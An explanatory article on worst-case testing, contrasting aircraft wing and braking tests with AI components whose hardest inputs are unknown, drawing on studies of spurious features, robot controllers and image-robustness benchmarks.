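# Worst-case testing of AI components, and why the worst case is often unknown

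## What a worst-case test is

A worst-case test puts a system under the hardest conditions it should ever meet. If the system passes, engineers conclude that it will also cope with easier conditions, and they leave most of those untested. The method depends on knowing which conditions are hardest. Engineers know this for many machines, but often not for AI components, which are the parts of a system that developers train on data instead of programming with rules.

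Worst-case testing works well for aircraft wings. On March 28, 2010, engineers loaded a test airframe of the 787 airliner to 150 percent of the most extreme forces expected in service (Boeing, 2010). The wings flexed upward by about 25 feet (7.6 metres). The test ran for more than two hours and produced thousands of data points every second, according to the trade publication FlightGlobal. Boeing analysed the data before announcing that the airframe had passed.

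After that, engineers didn't have to reproduce every gust and turn that an airliner meets in decades of flying, because they know from the mechanics of the structure that a wing that holds under the greatest load also holds under a lighter one. They also know the exception, which is that many light loads in succession can crack a part that survived a single heavy one. Boeing therefore ran a separate fatigue test on a full airframe, in addition to more than 100,000 smaller tests.

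The 150 percent comes from US law. The airworthiness rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) give the name *limit load* to the greatest load that engineers expect in service. They then apply a safety factor of 1.5:

$$\text{ultimate load} = 1.5 \times \text{limit load}$$

The structure must withstand limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. The wording of the safety factor dates from 1970 and was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026.

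The test in these same rules depends on extensive knowledge of aircraft. A manufacturer must prove the structure for "each critical loading condition" because no single load is hardest for every part of an aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations has separate sections for gusts, rolling, landing on one gear, braking on the ground and jacking. The manufacturer may rely on calculation only for kinds of structure where experience has shown it to be reliable. Without that experience, a later version of the Code requires load tests.

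### The terms

The *stimulus* is everything a tester presents to the system in one test: the inputs, the surroundings and the order in which things happen. For a wing, it includes where the forces act and how fast they rise, since a sudden load can stress a flexible structure more than an equal load applied slowly. A *factor* is one feature of the stimulus that the tester can vary. Airspeed is a factor in a flight test, and for a camera system the factors might be daylight, rain and the distance to a pedestrian. A *failure criterion* is the rule for deciding whether a response counts as a failure. For a wing, the rule might be that breaking within three seconds at ultimate load is a failure.

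A *response model* is an account of how the system's behaviour depends on the factors. It may be a set of equations, as in structural mechanics, or a sentence. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study of military testing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives the example of a landmine with a pressure sensor. Anyone who knows that weight sets it off can infer, without a test, that it will not distinguish a valid target from an invalid one. A robot sentry that fires at approaching enemies does much the same job, but testers can infer very little about it until they know how it identifies an enemy.

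With a response model, testers can draw conclusions about conditions they have not tried. This is called *extrapolation*, or *interpolation* when the untried condition lies between tested ones. Engineers know from aerodynamics roughly where the limits of an aircraft's safe flight lie, so they can test near those limits and infer safety everywhere between them, as Porter and colleagues explain. Test pilots start with the conditions in which they trust the design most, often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing, and work outward towards the limits in small steps, as the flight-test engineer Michael O'Connor describes in *The Right Stuff for AI*.

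A *safety margin* is the gap between the hardest condition the system has survived in testing and the hardest one expected in use. For the 787 wing, it was half the limit load. The margin leaves room for error in the estimate of the limit load, and it makes sense because more load is harder on the wing. It is not obvious what would make a street scene fifty percent harder than the hardest one expected.

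The *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving, is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, lists limits on environment, geography and time of day among the typical parts of a domain. A car's domain might be motorways by day in good weather. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must also detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state or hand control back to a driver.

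The inference itself takes one line. Let $d(x)$ stand for how far the system is from failing under stimulus $x$, with zero or less meaning that it fails, and let $S$ be the set of stimuli that the test should cover. The worst case is the stimulus $x^*$ in $S$ at which $d$ is smallest. If the system passes there, then

$$d(x) \ge d(x^*) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S,$$

and one test has covered the whole set. Nothing is wrong with the logic. The work lies in finding $x^*$, and for a wing the response model does most of it.

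### Three meanings of "worst case"

People use the term "worst case" loosely. It can mean the hardest stimulus, such as the heaviest load or the thickest fog. It can also mean the worst response, which is the largest error the system makes under any stimulus, or the worst consequence, which is the greatest harm that could follow. For an aircraft wing, the difference hardly matters, because the heaviest load causes the greatest stress, and if the wing breaks, the aircraft crashes.

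An image classifier can show the difference between the three. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, reproduces a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012, classified correctly. Researchers then altered many of the pixels by amounts so small that the report exaggerates them tenfold to make them visible. AlexNet classified the altered photograph as an ostrich, although it looks identical to the original.

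Anyone would rank this clear picture of a large yellow vehicle as a mild stimulus, yet the network's label was about as wrong as a label can be. The consequence depends on how the network is used, since the same error would be harmless in a photo album but could kill a child in a vehicle that has to stop for school buses. Researchers designed the alteration to cause the error, so the case doesn't show how often such errors occur in ordinary driving. It does show that a stimulus can look easy to a person and still be among the worst for the system.

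A poor response to a hard stimulus can also have mild consequences. Suppose a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The committee advises that the car should slow down and move closer until it can recognise the object. If the car does this, the failure causes only a short delay.

The worst consequence alone doesn't determine where testers should spend their effort. The National Academies define safety risk by both the frequency and the severity of harm, so frequent car crashes and very rare reactor meltdowns both count as safety risks.

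In a worst-case test, the worst case is most usefully defined as the stimulus, within a stated set, that brings the system closest to failing or makes it fail most badly. This depends on how the system responds, however harsh or mild the stimulus looks to a person. Testers can account for consequences by making the failure criterion stricter where an error would do more harm.

### What an AI component is

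An AI component usually works alongside ordinary parts. In a self-driving car, a trained network may detect pedestrians in the camera image while conventional software controls the brakes. Programmers wrote the procedure that the brake software follows. The network's developers instead chose a general form of calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and collected examples labeled with the right answers, such as images in which people had drawn boxes around the pedestrians.

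Training sets the parameters. The algorithm runs the examples through the network and computes a *loss*, a score that grows with every missed object, wrong label or misplaced box. It then changes the parameters to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and the National Academies point out that even zero loss on the training examples would not guarantee zero loss on new images. Once training stops, the parameters determine the network's output for every possible input, including the vast majority that no developer has looked at.

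An AI component's parameters generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the task, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), so a tester cannot read off the conditions under which the behaviour changes, as they can with conventional software. The component also lacks the written functional specification that conventional software has. In the National Academies committee's account, the training examples serve as the specification, and they cover only the situations that someone collected.

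### Average accuracy and the worst case

Training also aims at a different target from the one a safety engineer cares about. The usual training algorithm minimises the average loss over its $n$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's output on example $x_i$, $y_i$ for the right answer, and $\ell$ for the loss on that example. A worst-case objective would replace the average with the largest loss in the set $S$.

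A change that improves average accuracy can make the worst case worse. Suppose that 100 of a car's 10,000 training images show pedestrians at night, that the network gets all 100 right, and that every error counts the same. If a change of parameters corrects 150 daytime errors but makes the network fail on all 100 night images, there are 50 fewer errors in total. Average accuracy rises by half a percentage point, but the car can no longer detect pedestrians after dark. Real training is seldom so crude, but the National Academies describe the same tendency of statistical learning to give up performance on rare cases to gain it on common ones.

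Machine-learning researchers, too, mostly report average accuracy. The National Academies committee described practice as of the end of 2024. The best result it cited on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was 97.0 percent accuracy, or a 3 percent error rate. It compared this with the error rate that safety engineers commonly expect of a safety-critical system, which is $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion. Taken at face value, the two error rates differ by a factor of 30 million.

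The comparison is rough. The ImageNet figure, from a 2019 paper, is in errors per photograph, whereas safety standards often use dangerous failures per hour of operation. A wrong label also does not always cause a dangerous failure. The committee does not expect better training alone to close the gap. It wants engineers to design the surrounding system to stay safe when the component makes a mistake, for instance by adding radar or lidar for when the camera fails.

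A failure rate of one in a billion is still an average, and a component with that rate might fail every time under one rare combination of conditions. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) describes a webinar at which Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, said that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy. For safety-critical systems, he said, the worry is worst-case accuracy, especially where an error could mean hitting a pedestrian or a worker. The committee's chair, George Pappas, added that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers try to build models that work in every environment. Without a restricted domain, testers have no clear set of conditions in which to look for a worst case.

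The committee's proposal falls between the two aims. Developers would divide the operational domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and require a lower error rate in those where an error would do more harm. This would prevent training from sacrificing accuracy in a rare scenario for accuracy in a common one, provided that someone had listed the rare one. The error rate within each scenario would still be an average.

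Testers therefore have to examine the worst case in its own right, and the Department of Defense advises them to characterise it separately from average performance, possibly with different methods. The department also explains why characterising the worst case is so much harder for AI components than for aircraft. An aircraft's behaviour can also change abruptly, but engineers know from physics to expect such a change near Mach 1, the speed of sound, and can plan their tests around it. For most learned models, no physical or empirical theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur.

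A wing tester derives the hardest load from a model of how the wing responds to loads. The tester of an AI component usually has no such model, and so needs another way to find the hardest stimulus.

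## What must be true for one test to cover untested conditions

Testers cannot look up the worst case $x^*$, so they test the stimulus $x_t$ that they believe is the hardest in the set $S$. A pass shows only that $d(x_t) > 0$, where $d$ is the system's distance from failure. It covers the rest of $S$ only if $d(x) \ge d(x_t)$ for every $x$ in $S$. The test cannot establish this condition, which concerns stimuli that nobody has tried, so testers have to infer it from a response model or from experience with similar systems.

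Testers sometimes assume that one test covers untested conditions. *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen* (2019), a German paper on testing automated driving, starts from a traffic situation whose factors can each vary within a range. A computer search looks for the combination that is worst for the car. If the car stays within its safe limits there, testers assume that it is safe for every other combination. This assumption can be wrong, because the search can stop at a combination that is bad but not the worst.

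A safety margin also helps. If the system passes the test by a margin of $m = d(x_t)$, it will pass on every stimulus in the set even if testers misidentified the hardest one, as long as the true worst case is less than $m$ closer to failure than the tested stimulus. But testers can only choose a sensible margin if they know roughly how much closer to failure the true worst case might be.

### A car's stopping distance

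Ordinary braking shows the inference at its best. A car that has to stop first travels some distance while the driver or the computer reacts, and then some more while it brakes:

$$D = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the reaction time, $\mu$ the friction coefficient between tyres and road, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The second term comes from setting the car's energy of motion, $\tfrac{1}{2}Mv^2$, equal to the energy that friction removes over the braking distance, which is $\mu M g$ times that distance. The mass $M$ cancels out.

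Suppose that the car must stop within 150 metres at any speed up to 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with friction as low as 0.4 and a reaction time of up to one second. More speed lengthens both terms. A slower reaction lengthens the first term, and less friction lengthens the second. None of these effects reverses at any setting of the other factors, so the worst case is the corner where all three are at their worst:

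$$D = 30 \times 1 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 0.4 \times 9.81} \approx 30 + 115 = 145 \text{ metres}$$

If a real car passes at this corner, that one test covers all three ranges. Testers don't need to repeat it on a dry road or at half the speed, where the formula gives much shorter distances.

But the formula leaves out the slope of the road. On a 5 percent downhill gradient, gravity works against the brakes, and the stopping distance at the same corner rises to about 161 metres. The car would fail, even though the testers had found the worst case for the three factors they considered.

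### The five premises

The stopping-distance test works because several things are true of the car and of the test. They can be stated as five premises:

1. Testers know the factors that drive the response, and they vary them.
2. Testers know which settings of those factors are harder for the system, including in combination.
3. The response changes by no more than a bounded amount between nearby stimuli.
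4. Testers can recognise a failure when it happens.
5. The system under test is the system that goes into service, and it treats a test as it treats real use.

A single worst-case test needs premises 1, 2, 4 and 5. It doesn't need premise 3 if testers can produce the hardest stimulus exactly. If the component passes on that stimulus and every other one is easier, no sudden change elsewhere can turn a pass into a failure. But if the set includes friction down to 0.40 and the wettest available track has a friction of 0.42, testers need premise 3 to extend the result from 0.42 to 0.40.

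Inference between tested points needs premises 1, 3, 4 and 5. It doesn't need premise 2, because testers who know how quickly the response can change can space their tests closely enough without knowing which conditions are harder.

Omitting the slope of the road is a failure of premise 1, and similar omissions happen in practice. Pissoort and Armstrong, in *Why is the IEEE Developing a Standard on Managing Risks*, describe an electric motor drive whose radio interference engineers measured at 25°C with a light load. When they repeated the measurement at 40°C, with full load and a supply voltage 10 percent higher, the interference was 20 decibels stronger, or ten times the voltage or field strength. The usual test standards fix the temperature, voltage and load, so a test that followed them would not have revealed the increase.

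Premise 2 fails when a factor is hardest somewhere in the middle of its range. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, analyse a car that joins a main road at constant speed while another car approaches along it, also at constant speed. The two can collide only if both are within a distance $r$ of the merging point at the same moment, which requires

$$\left|\frac{x_e}{v_e} - \frac{x_a}{v_a}\right| \le \frac{r}{v_e} + \frac{r}{v_a}$$

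Here $x_e$ and $v_e$ are the joining car's distance from the merging point and its speed, and $x_a$ and $v_a$ are those of the other car. The left-hand side is the difference between their arrival times. Suppose $r$ is 5 metres, the joining car is 100 metres away and driving at 10 metres per second, and the other car is 200 metres away. A collision is possible only if the other car's speed is between about 18.6 and 21.6 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, it passes the merging point more than three seconds before the joining car.

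A tester who took the highest speed as the worst case would therefore see a pass, even if the joining car could not detect other traffic at all. Denser traffic isn't always harder either. Li and colleagues point out that it can also slow vehicles down, which may lower the risk.

A combination of conditions can be harder to handle than each condition alone would suggest. Armstrong and Pissoort (2019), in *Why do we need new standards for EMI Functional Safety Risks?*, cite work by Michel Mardiguian on electronic equipment exposed to two kinds of electromagnetic interference at once. One disturbance, such as a radio field, could seriously weaken the equipment's resistance to another, such as a burst of fast pulses. Testing the equipment against each disturbance separately would not reveal this.

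Test engineers take trouble over premises 4 and 5, even though both sound trivial. The US Department of Defense's *Requirements for the Control of Electromagnetic Interference Characteristics of Subsystems and Equipment* (2026) is a standard for testing military electronics. It instructs testers to watch for malfunctions through displays, sounds and built-in self-checks, and to allow for weaknesses in this monitoring in the test plan. When testers step through radio frequencies, they must stay at each one for at least three seconds, or longer if the equipment takes longer to respond. Otherwise they could move on before a failure became visible.

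The same standard requires the hardware and software to be representative of what the factory will produce. Manufacturers sometimes submit early versions with different circuit boards or unfinished software, and engineers then find it hard to work out by analysis whether the results still apply.

The last part of premise 5 is that the system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. This is obvious for a wing, which bends the same way under the same forces in a hangar and in the air. But an AI component might respond to anything in its input, including details that occur only on a test track.

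### How many tests each premise saves

The value of premise 2 becomes clear when there are many factors. Suppose a system depends on ten, each with a lowest and a highest setting. If testers know which direction is harder for every factor, they can set all ten to their worst values and run one test, as with the braking car.

Now suppose they know only that the response is *monotonic* in each factor, meaning that with the other nine held fixed, moving the factor in one direction never makes the test easier. They don't know which direction this is, and it may depend on the other nine. The worst case must still lie at a corner, where every factor is at one end of its range. From any stimulus, a tester could move the first factor to its harder end, then the second, and so on. No move makes the test easier, so the corner reached after ten moves is at least as hard as the starting point. There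 are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ corners, and testers have to try them all.

If the response isn't monotonic, the worst case can be anywhere in the range of conditions. Testing every combination of ten factors at ten levels each takes $10^{10}$, or ten billion, tests.

| What testers know about the ten factors | Tests needed | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| The harder direction of every factor | 1 | 1 minute |
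| The response is monotonic, but the directions are unknown | 1,024 | About 17 hours |
| No directions, so ten levels of each factor | 10 billion | About 19,000 years |

The middle case is often easier than the table suggests. If the harder end of each factor stays the same whatever values the others take, about a dozen tests are enough: one baseline, ten that each change a single factor, and one with every factor at its harder end. This only works if testers can measure how close the system came to failing, because a bare pass or fail may not reveal which end is harder.

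The last row is plausible. Armstrong and Pissoort consider a small digital device with four 8-bit inputs and sixteen on-off switches. It has $2^{48}$ possible input combinations, or about 280 trillion. Trying them all would take 326 days at 100 nanoseconds each. A full interference test would have to repeat this at every radio frequency. They estimate that the 230 frequencies between 10 and 100 megahertz alone would take 207 years, with the antenna in a single position.

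Test results alone don't justify extrapolating from tested to untested states of a digital system. But the conclusion that nobody can ever extrapolate is too strong as a general rule, because engineers can read a program that people wrote and see that it treats two inputs alike.

### Inference between tested points

Even ten billion tests would leave gaps between the levels. To cover the gaps, testers need premise 3, which mathematicians write as

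$$|d(x) - d(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for any two stimuli $x$ and $x'$ in the set. $\|x - x'\|$ is the distance between them on some agreed scale, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the system's distance from failure can change. If every stimulus lies within $\delta$ of a tested one, and the system passes every test with more than $L\delta$ to spare, then it passes everywhere in the set.

For the braking car at the lowest friction and the slowest reaction, stopping distance grows by at most 8.6 metres for each extra metre per second of speed. The car has about 5 metres to spare at top speed. A tester who knew this bound, but not that higher speeds are harder, would need to space tests near top speed about 1.2 metres per second apart. With premise 2, one test at top speed is enough.

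Testers need a basis for choosing both $L$ and the scale of distance. In radio-interference tests, engineers raise the frequency in steps and hope that no weakness is narrow enough to fit between two steps. Electronic equipment tends to be weakest near its resonances, the frequencies at which its cables or casing pick up radio energy most efficiently. The Department of Defense bases its step sizes on the widths of resonances observed in earlier tests, and tells testers to use smaller steps for equipment with unusually narrow resonances.

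*Will 4% Steps Find Radiated Susceptibilities?* (In Compliance, 2021), a reprinted conference paper by two HP engineers, checks such an assumption against data. An international standard for radio immunity lets laboratories raise the frequency in steps of 1 percent at the required field strength, which is 3 volts per metre for the office products in the study, or in steps of 4 percent at twice that strength. The second option is faster, but it is as strict as the first only if each weakness covers a wide enough range of frequencies for the larger steps to find it.

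The engineers fitted a parabola, $v = af^2 + bf + c$, to the weak region of each product, where $f$ counts frequency steps of 1 percent and $v$ is the highest field strength the product withstood. A larger $a$ means a narrower weakness. In the borderline case, the dip reaches 3 V/m at its centre and returns to 6 V/m two steps away on either side, so it just touches two neighbouring 4 percent steps. The rise of 3 V/m over two steps gives $3 = a \times 2^2$, or $a = 0.75$.

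For nine printers, scanners and other products with weaknesses below 400 megahertz, $a$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.68, which supports the faster test. The laboratory had recorded no failures above 1 gigahertz, so the engineers exposed a USB memory drive and a mobile phone to fields far above the usual level. The values of $a$ were 0.87 and 2.57, and a 4 percent step could have missed either weakness.

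The engineers acknowledge that they can conclude little about typical equipment from two samples tested under extreme fields. They also had no data on failures between 400 megahertz and 1 gigahertz. Still, the results show that a step size that is safe in one part of a frequency range may be unsafe in another, and that engineers can find this out only by measuring the response in finer steps than the test requires.

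### When a stronger stimulus is not a harder one

Interference tests also provide a striking failure of premise 2 in conventional electronics. Armstrong and Pissoort describe two cases, known to one of them from personal experience, in which equipment passed immunity tests at field strengths of up to 100 V/m. The strength of the test signal rose and fell a thousand times a second, a variation that engineers call *modulation* at 1 kilohertz. When the modulation matched the frequency at which the equipment's own circuit worked, the equipment could withstand no more than 0.01 V/m. The difference is

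$$20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{100}{0.01}\right) = 80 \text{ dB},$$

or a factor of 10,000 in field strength.

The Department of Defense's standard explains that a modulated radio wave enters electronics through cables and openings in the casing. Components whose output isn't proportional to their input then extract the modulation from the wave, much as a radio receiver extracts a voice. The modulation's effect depends on which frequencies the circuit lets through and how it processes them.

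In both cases the equipment used sensors powered by alternating current, according to Pissoort and Armstrong. The circuit that reads such a sensor typically detects the signal at the frequency of the current and filters out other frequencies. If these circuits worked that way, the filter would have removed most of the interference at 1 kilohertz, however strong it was, but weak interference at the frequency of the current would have passed through as if it were a measurement.

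A stronger field is still a harder test if the modulation stays the same. But testers cannot rank fields with different modulations by strength alone, because a weak field with one modulation can be far worse than a strong field with another. The testers had used the maximum field strength, but they had not found the hardest modulation.

A larger safety margin would not have solved the problem. According to Electronic Design's *EMC Failures Happen*, critical equipment is normally tested at double the worst expected conditions. Doubling the field strength adds 6 dB. That allows for some error in the estimated interference strength, but it is tiny compared with 80 dB and does not change the modulation.

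Two cases cannot show how common such weaknesses are, and engineers found both by accident. The equipment also had to undergo a test in which the signal switched abruptly on and off a thousand times a second. Such a signal contains weaker components at higher frequencies, called harmonics, and one of these happened to be close to the frequency at which the equipment was vulnerable. A slightly different circuit might have passed this test too.

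An early version of the US military's standard required testers to use the modulation that was worst for each piece of equipment. According to the 2026 version, this modulation "usually was not known or determined" and might have had little to do with the signals that equipment meets in service. The standard now prescribes, for the main radio-field test, the signal that switches abruptly on and off at 1 kilohertz, partly because that frequency is within the working range of most analogue circuits and the signal's harmonics can disturb digital ones.

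No single modulation is the hardest test for all equipment. The Department of Defense suggests that testers consider switching the signal off and on every second for slow-reacting equipment such as flight controls, but warns that other equipment may respond less because it can recover during the pauses. The prescribed signal makes results comparable between laboratories, but a pass does not cover every other modulation.

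### Flight envelopes and decisions

The radio cases surprised the people involved, but Armstrong and Pissoort note that specialists in electronic warfare already knew that a signal does the most damage when its modulation matches the activity of the target's circuits. Engineers who suspect such a weakness can find the working frequency from the circuit's design and test at that frequency.

Aircraft testers are in an even better position, since they can use aerodynamics to predict the edges of the *flight envelope*, the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. Porter and colleagues contrast this with systems that make decisions. Aerospace engineers are confident that the factors they vary in a test drive the aircraft's performance, so most of their remaining uncertainty comes from imprecise measurements, imperfect tests and unrecorded factors. They can also reuse the theory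 for other aircraft.

Neither advantage carries over to a *black-box* system, where testers can't usefully trace how it gets from inputs to decisions. The factors that matter are then the pieces of information the system relies on, and testers may vary the wrong ones. Porter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car trained in places where the ground rises at the edge of the road, as it does at a kerb or a bank. The car might learn to find the edge by looking for the rise. It would then succeed in every test there but drive off a cliff, where the ground doesn't rise. Another car trained for the same task might rely on something else, so testers can't assume that what they learned about the first applies to it.

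The stopping-distance formula still holds for an automated car, since the tyres and brakes obey the same mechanics. But the reaction time $t$ now includes the time the AI component takes to detect the obstacle, which may depend on the light, the background and what a pedestrian is wearing. Testers can no longer treat one second as the worst case for $t$ unless they know which images delay detection the most. Premise 2 therefore remains open for the AI component, although it holds for the brakes.

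Porter and colleagues see two ways to provide assurance: test every situation, which is impossible for most decision systems, or generalise from some situations to the rest. Generalising requires a model of how the system decides. The less testers understand about this, the closer an untested condition must be to a tested one for them to generalise safely. The model can be incomplete or partly wrong as long as its predictions are good enough. Porter and colleagues suggest that common sense is a fairly strong model of how people decide, but that applying it to an AI system is risky.

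It might seem possible to avoid the need for such a model by ranking the situations themselves. Li and colleagues offer a precise way of doing this. A *control policy*, in their terms, is the sequence of movements that a car carries out in response to a situation. One situation is at least as critical as another if every policy that would be safe in it would also be safe in the other:

$$\text{Safe}(\text{harder}) \subseteq \text{Safe}(\text{easier})$$

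For simple encounters between two vehicles, engineers can rank situations by difficulty from speeds and distances, without knowing anything about the software. A car that was safe in the harder of two situations would also be safe in the easier one if it drove exactly the same way in both.

But an autopilot chooses its policy separately in each situation. It may brake in time when another car is close, then pull out in front of one that is further away, even though braking would have been safe both times. The ranking is based on what a car could safely do, so it doesn't guarantee that an autopilot that passes a more critical test will also pass the less critical ones. Li and colleagues call an autopilot *rational* if it has this property. They write that most test methods assume this, yet most of the eight open autopilots they tested did not satisfy this property and a related one about consistency.

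## When testers do not know which inputs are harder for the system

Testers know from physics which factors affect a car's braking and which settings make braking harder. The factors that matter for an AI component are whatever information it came to rely on in training, and nobody chose or recorded them.

Testers usually start from the task. Porter and colleagues advise them to ask experts on the task which information changes the right decision, and experts on the system which conditions make that decision difficult. For a car that has to stay on the road, the list might include lane width, the curve ahead, fog and low sun. But Porter and colleagues warn that testers may discover some factors only through experiments, because useful information often occurs together with irrelevant information, and training can lead a system to rely on either.

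### How training can settle on the wrong feature

The car from the previous section learned to find the edge of the road by looking for a rise in the ground. Suppose each spot in the camera image has only two features: the paving either ends there or continues, and the ground either rises or stays level. The edge of the road is where the paving ends. All the training images come from places with kerbs or banks, so the ground rises wherever the paving ends and nowhere else.

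Four simple rules fit these images perfectly. They disagree only about places that the training images don't include:

| Rule the car might learn | Kerb (in training) | Open road (in training) | Cliff (paving ends, no rise) | Speed bump (rise, paving continues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge where the paving ends | Edge | No edge | Edge | No edge |
| Edge where the ground rises | Edge | No edge | No edge | Edge |
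| Edge only where both happen | Edge | No edge | No edge | No edge |
| Edge where either happens | Edge | No edge | Edge | Edge |

Only the top rule is right everywhere, but all four have a training loss of zero, so the loss does not favor it. Test images from the same places would not distinguish the rules either. Which one the car learns depends on details such as the network's starting parameters and how easily it can extract each feature.

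Training can even favour the wrong rule. Suppose fallen leaves hide the end of the paving in 5 percent of the training images, while the rise in the ground is visible in all of them. A car that looks for the end of the paving will then make some mistakes in training, while one that looks for the rise will make none, so an algorithm that lowers the average loss will tend to produce a car that looks for the rise.

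Testers might try this car in fog, at night, and on a wet road with worn markings, and it could pass even under the worst combination of these conditions. They would have no obvious reason to vary the height of the ground beside the road, because human drivers can notice a cliff without a kerb.

### The cliff as a failed prediction

The car performs perfectly until it reaches the cliff, where it fails fatally. It looks for a rise, finds none and drives on, exactly as it did everywhere else. Porter and colleagues therefore argue that the sudden change is in the accuracy of the testers' predictions, not in the car's behavior, and that the failure is evidence that the testers' response model was wrong. They say many people in military testing would instead call the cliff a *discontinuity* and search for other places where performance turns from good to bad.

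In symbols, let $\hat d(x)$ be the distance from failure that the testers' response model predicts for stimulus $x$, and $d(x)$ the actual distance. A search for bad performance looks for stimuli where $d(x) \le 0$. Porter and colleagues would rather look for stimuli where

$$|d(x) - \hat d(x)|$$

is large, whether the system did worse than predicted or better. An unexpected success also means that the response model is wrong, and it weakens the case for every other prediction that testers have made with it. Bad behaviour that they can predict is less of a problem, because the people who use the system can plan around it.

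Testers who see the failure at the cliff as an isolated defect will add cliffs to the training images and the test list. If they see it as evidence against their response model, they will ask what the car was using to find the edge, then test it in places where the possible rules would give different answers, such as at a speed bump or on a road level with the field beside it.

The argument rests on a thought experiment, and Porter and colleagues claim only that uniform processing is the more likely explanation in systems such as neural networks. Their advice also requires a response model that makes definite predictions. A tester who expects only that the car will usually stay on the road learns little about its inner rule when it leaves the road.

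### Robots that reach for a missing object

Something similar happens in real systems. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a set of simulated tests for robot arms controlled by neural networks, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one task, the instruction is to pick up some alphabet soup and put it in a basket.

Controllers that did well on the standard tasks still went through the grasping motion after the researchers removed the target object. When the researchers moved the object, the arms reached for its usual place. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless text, the arms moved almost as before, so the wording of the instruction had little influence on the movements in those cases. The researchers caution that these observations don't prove that the controllers had memorised the tasks.

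This can make a routine test misleading. The researchers also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. One of the stronger controllers, $\pi_{0.5}$ from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 93.3 percent of runs with either wording. A controller that ignored the instruction altogether would also do equally well with both wordings, so a tester who concluded that $\pi_{0.5}$ copes well with unfamiliar wording could be wrong. To check whether the controller follows the instruction, testers would have to change what the instruction means, for example by asking for a different object in the same scene.

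### Human and machine difficulty

Testers who vary the right factors still need to know which settings are harder for the system. What people find hard may be a poor guide. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, warned that two inputs that seem almost the same to a person may not be similar for a machine-learning system. Researchers have since measured how much human and machine difficulty differ.

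Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested models that answer written questions about images. They altered the images in 49 ways, 42 of them at three levels of severity, each chosen to look worse than the last. Their main comparison covered nine models. One of their two question sets was a sample of 869 questions from MMBench, where these models depend heavily on the image.

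Severe darkening reduced accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average. Mild *glass blur*, which makes a picture look as if it were behind frosted glass, reduced it by 8.1 points, although the darkened pictures look far worse to a person. These models cut each image into small patches. Saxena and colleagues suspect that glass blur does more harm because it disturbs the arrangement of detail within each patch, whereas darkening leaves it intact.

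That doesn't explain their finding that glass blur did less damage as it became stronger. The InternVL3.5 family of models lost 9.8 points at the mildest level, 8.3 at the middle level and 7.1 at the strongest. A tester who assumed the strongest blur was the worst case and tested only that would have recorded the smallest of the three losses.

Glass blur was an extreme case, but reversals were common. In 30.2 percent of model-alteration pairs on MMBench, accuracy rose from one severity level to the next. This figure probably overstates the problem, because Saxena and colleagues counted every reversal, however small, and a single question is worth about 0.1 points. Severity was still a fair guide on average. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in 2 of 378 cases at the mildest level and in 38 of 378 at the strongest.

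A fairly accurate guide to which inputs are harder is enough for choosing a varied set of tests, but not for choosing a single worst-case test, because the hardest input can be an exception to the guide.

People's ranking of which inputs are harder is more accurate for some other systems. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports tests of four detectors, which find and label objects in photographs. All four did steadily worse as the distortions grew stronger, and this was also true for most of the individual types of distortion. These results are averages over a large collection of photographs, so some photographs may still have become easier for the detectors as the distortion increased.

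The severity scale is also partly set by convention. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the levels usually come from the settings of whichever software a tester uses, and different packages use the same name for different operations. A detector that works on images altered with one package's "Gaussian blur" may fail on blur from a moving camera, even if the images look much alike.

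Robot arms sometimes did better in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* with an outdated camera image than with live ones, even though testers would expect the outdated image to make the task harder. In some of the tests, something changed in the middle of a task, such as the position of the camera. The researchers compared controllers that received live images with controllers that, for about an eighth of the length of a normal run, received only the last image from before the change. When the camera moved, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 16.3 percent of runs with live images and in 38.8 percent with the old one. Four of the five controllers did better with the old image in this test, and four of five also did better with it when an obstacle appeared in the arm's path.

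A likely reason is that the old image still looked like the training images, so the arm continued with a movement that was often good enough. On a real robot, continuing blindly past an obstacle could be dangerous, so the higher success rate doesn't mean the behaviour was safer.

### Irrelevant text

Testers might rank mathematics problems for a language model by the number of steps or the size of the numbers, as a teacher would. A teacher would be less likely to think of adding an irrelevant detail. For example, a problem that asks how much money is in a savings account could also mention that the account holder owns forty stamps.

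*Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant quantities to word problems. This made the problems longer without changing the solution or making the mathematics harder, but the models often used these quantities in their calculations and got the answer wrong.

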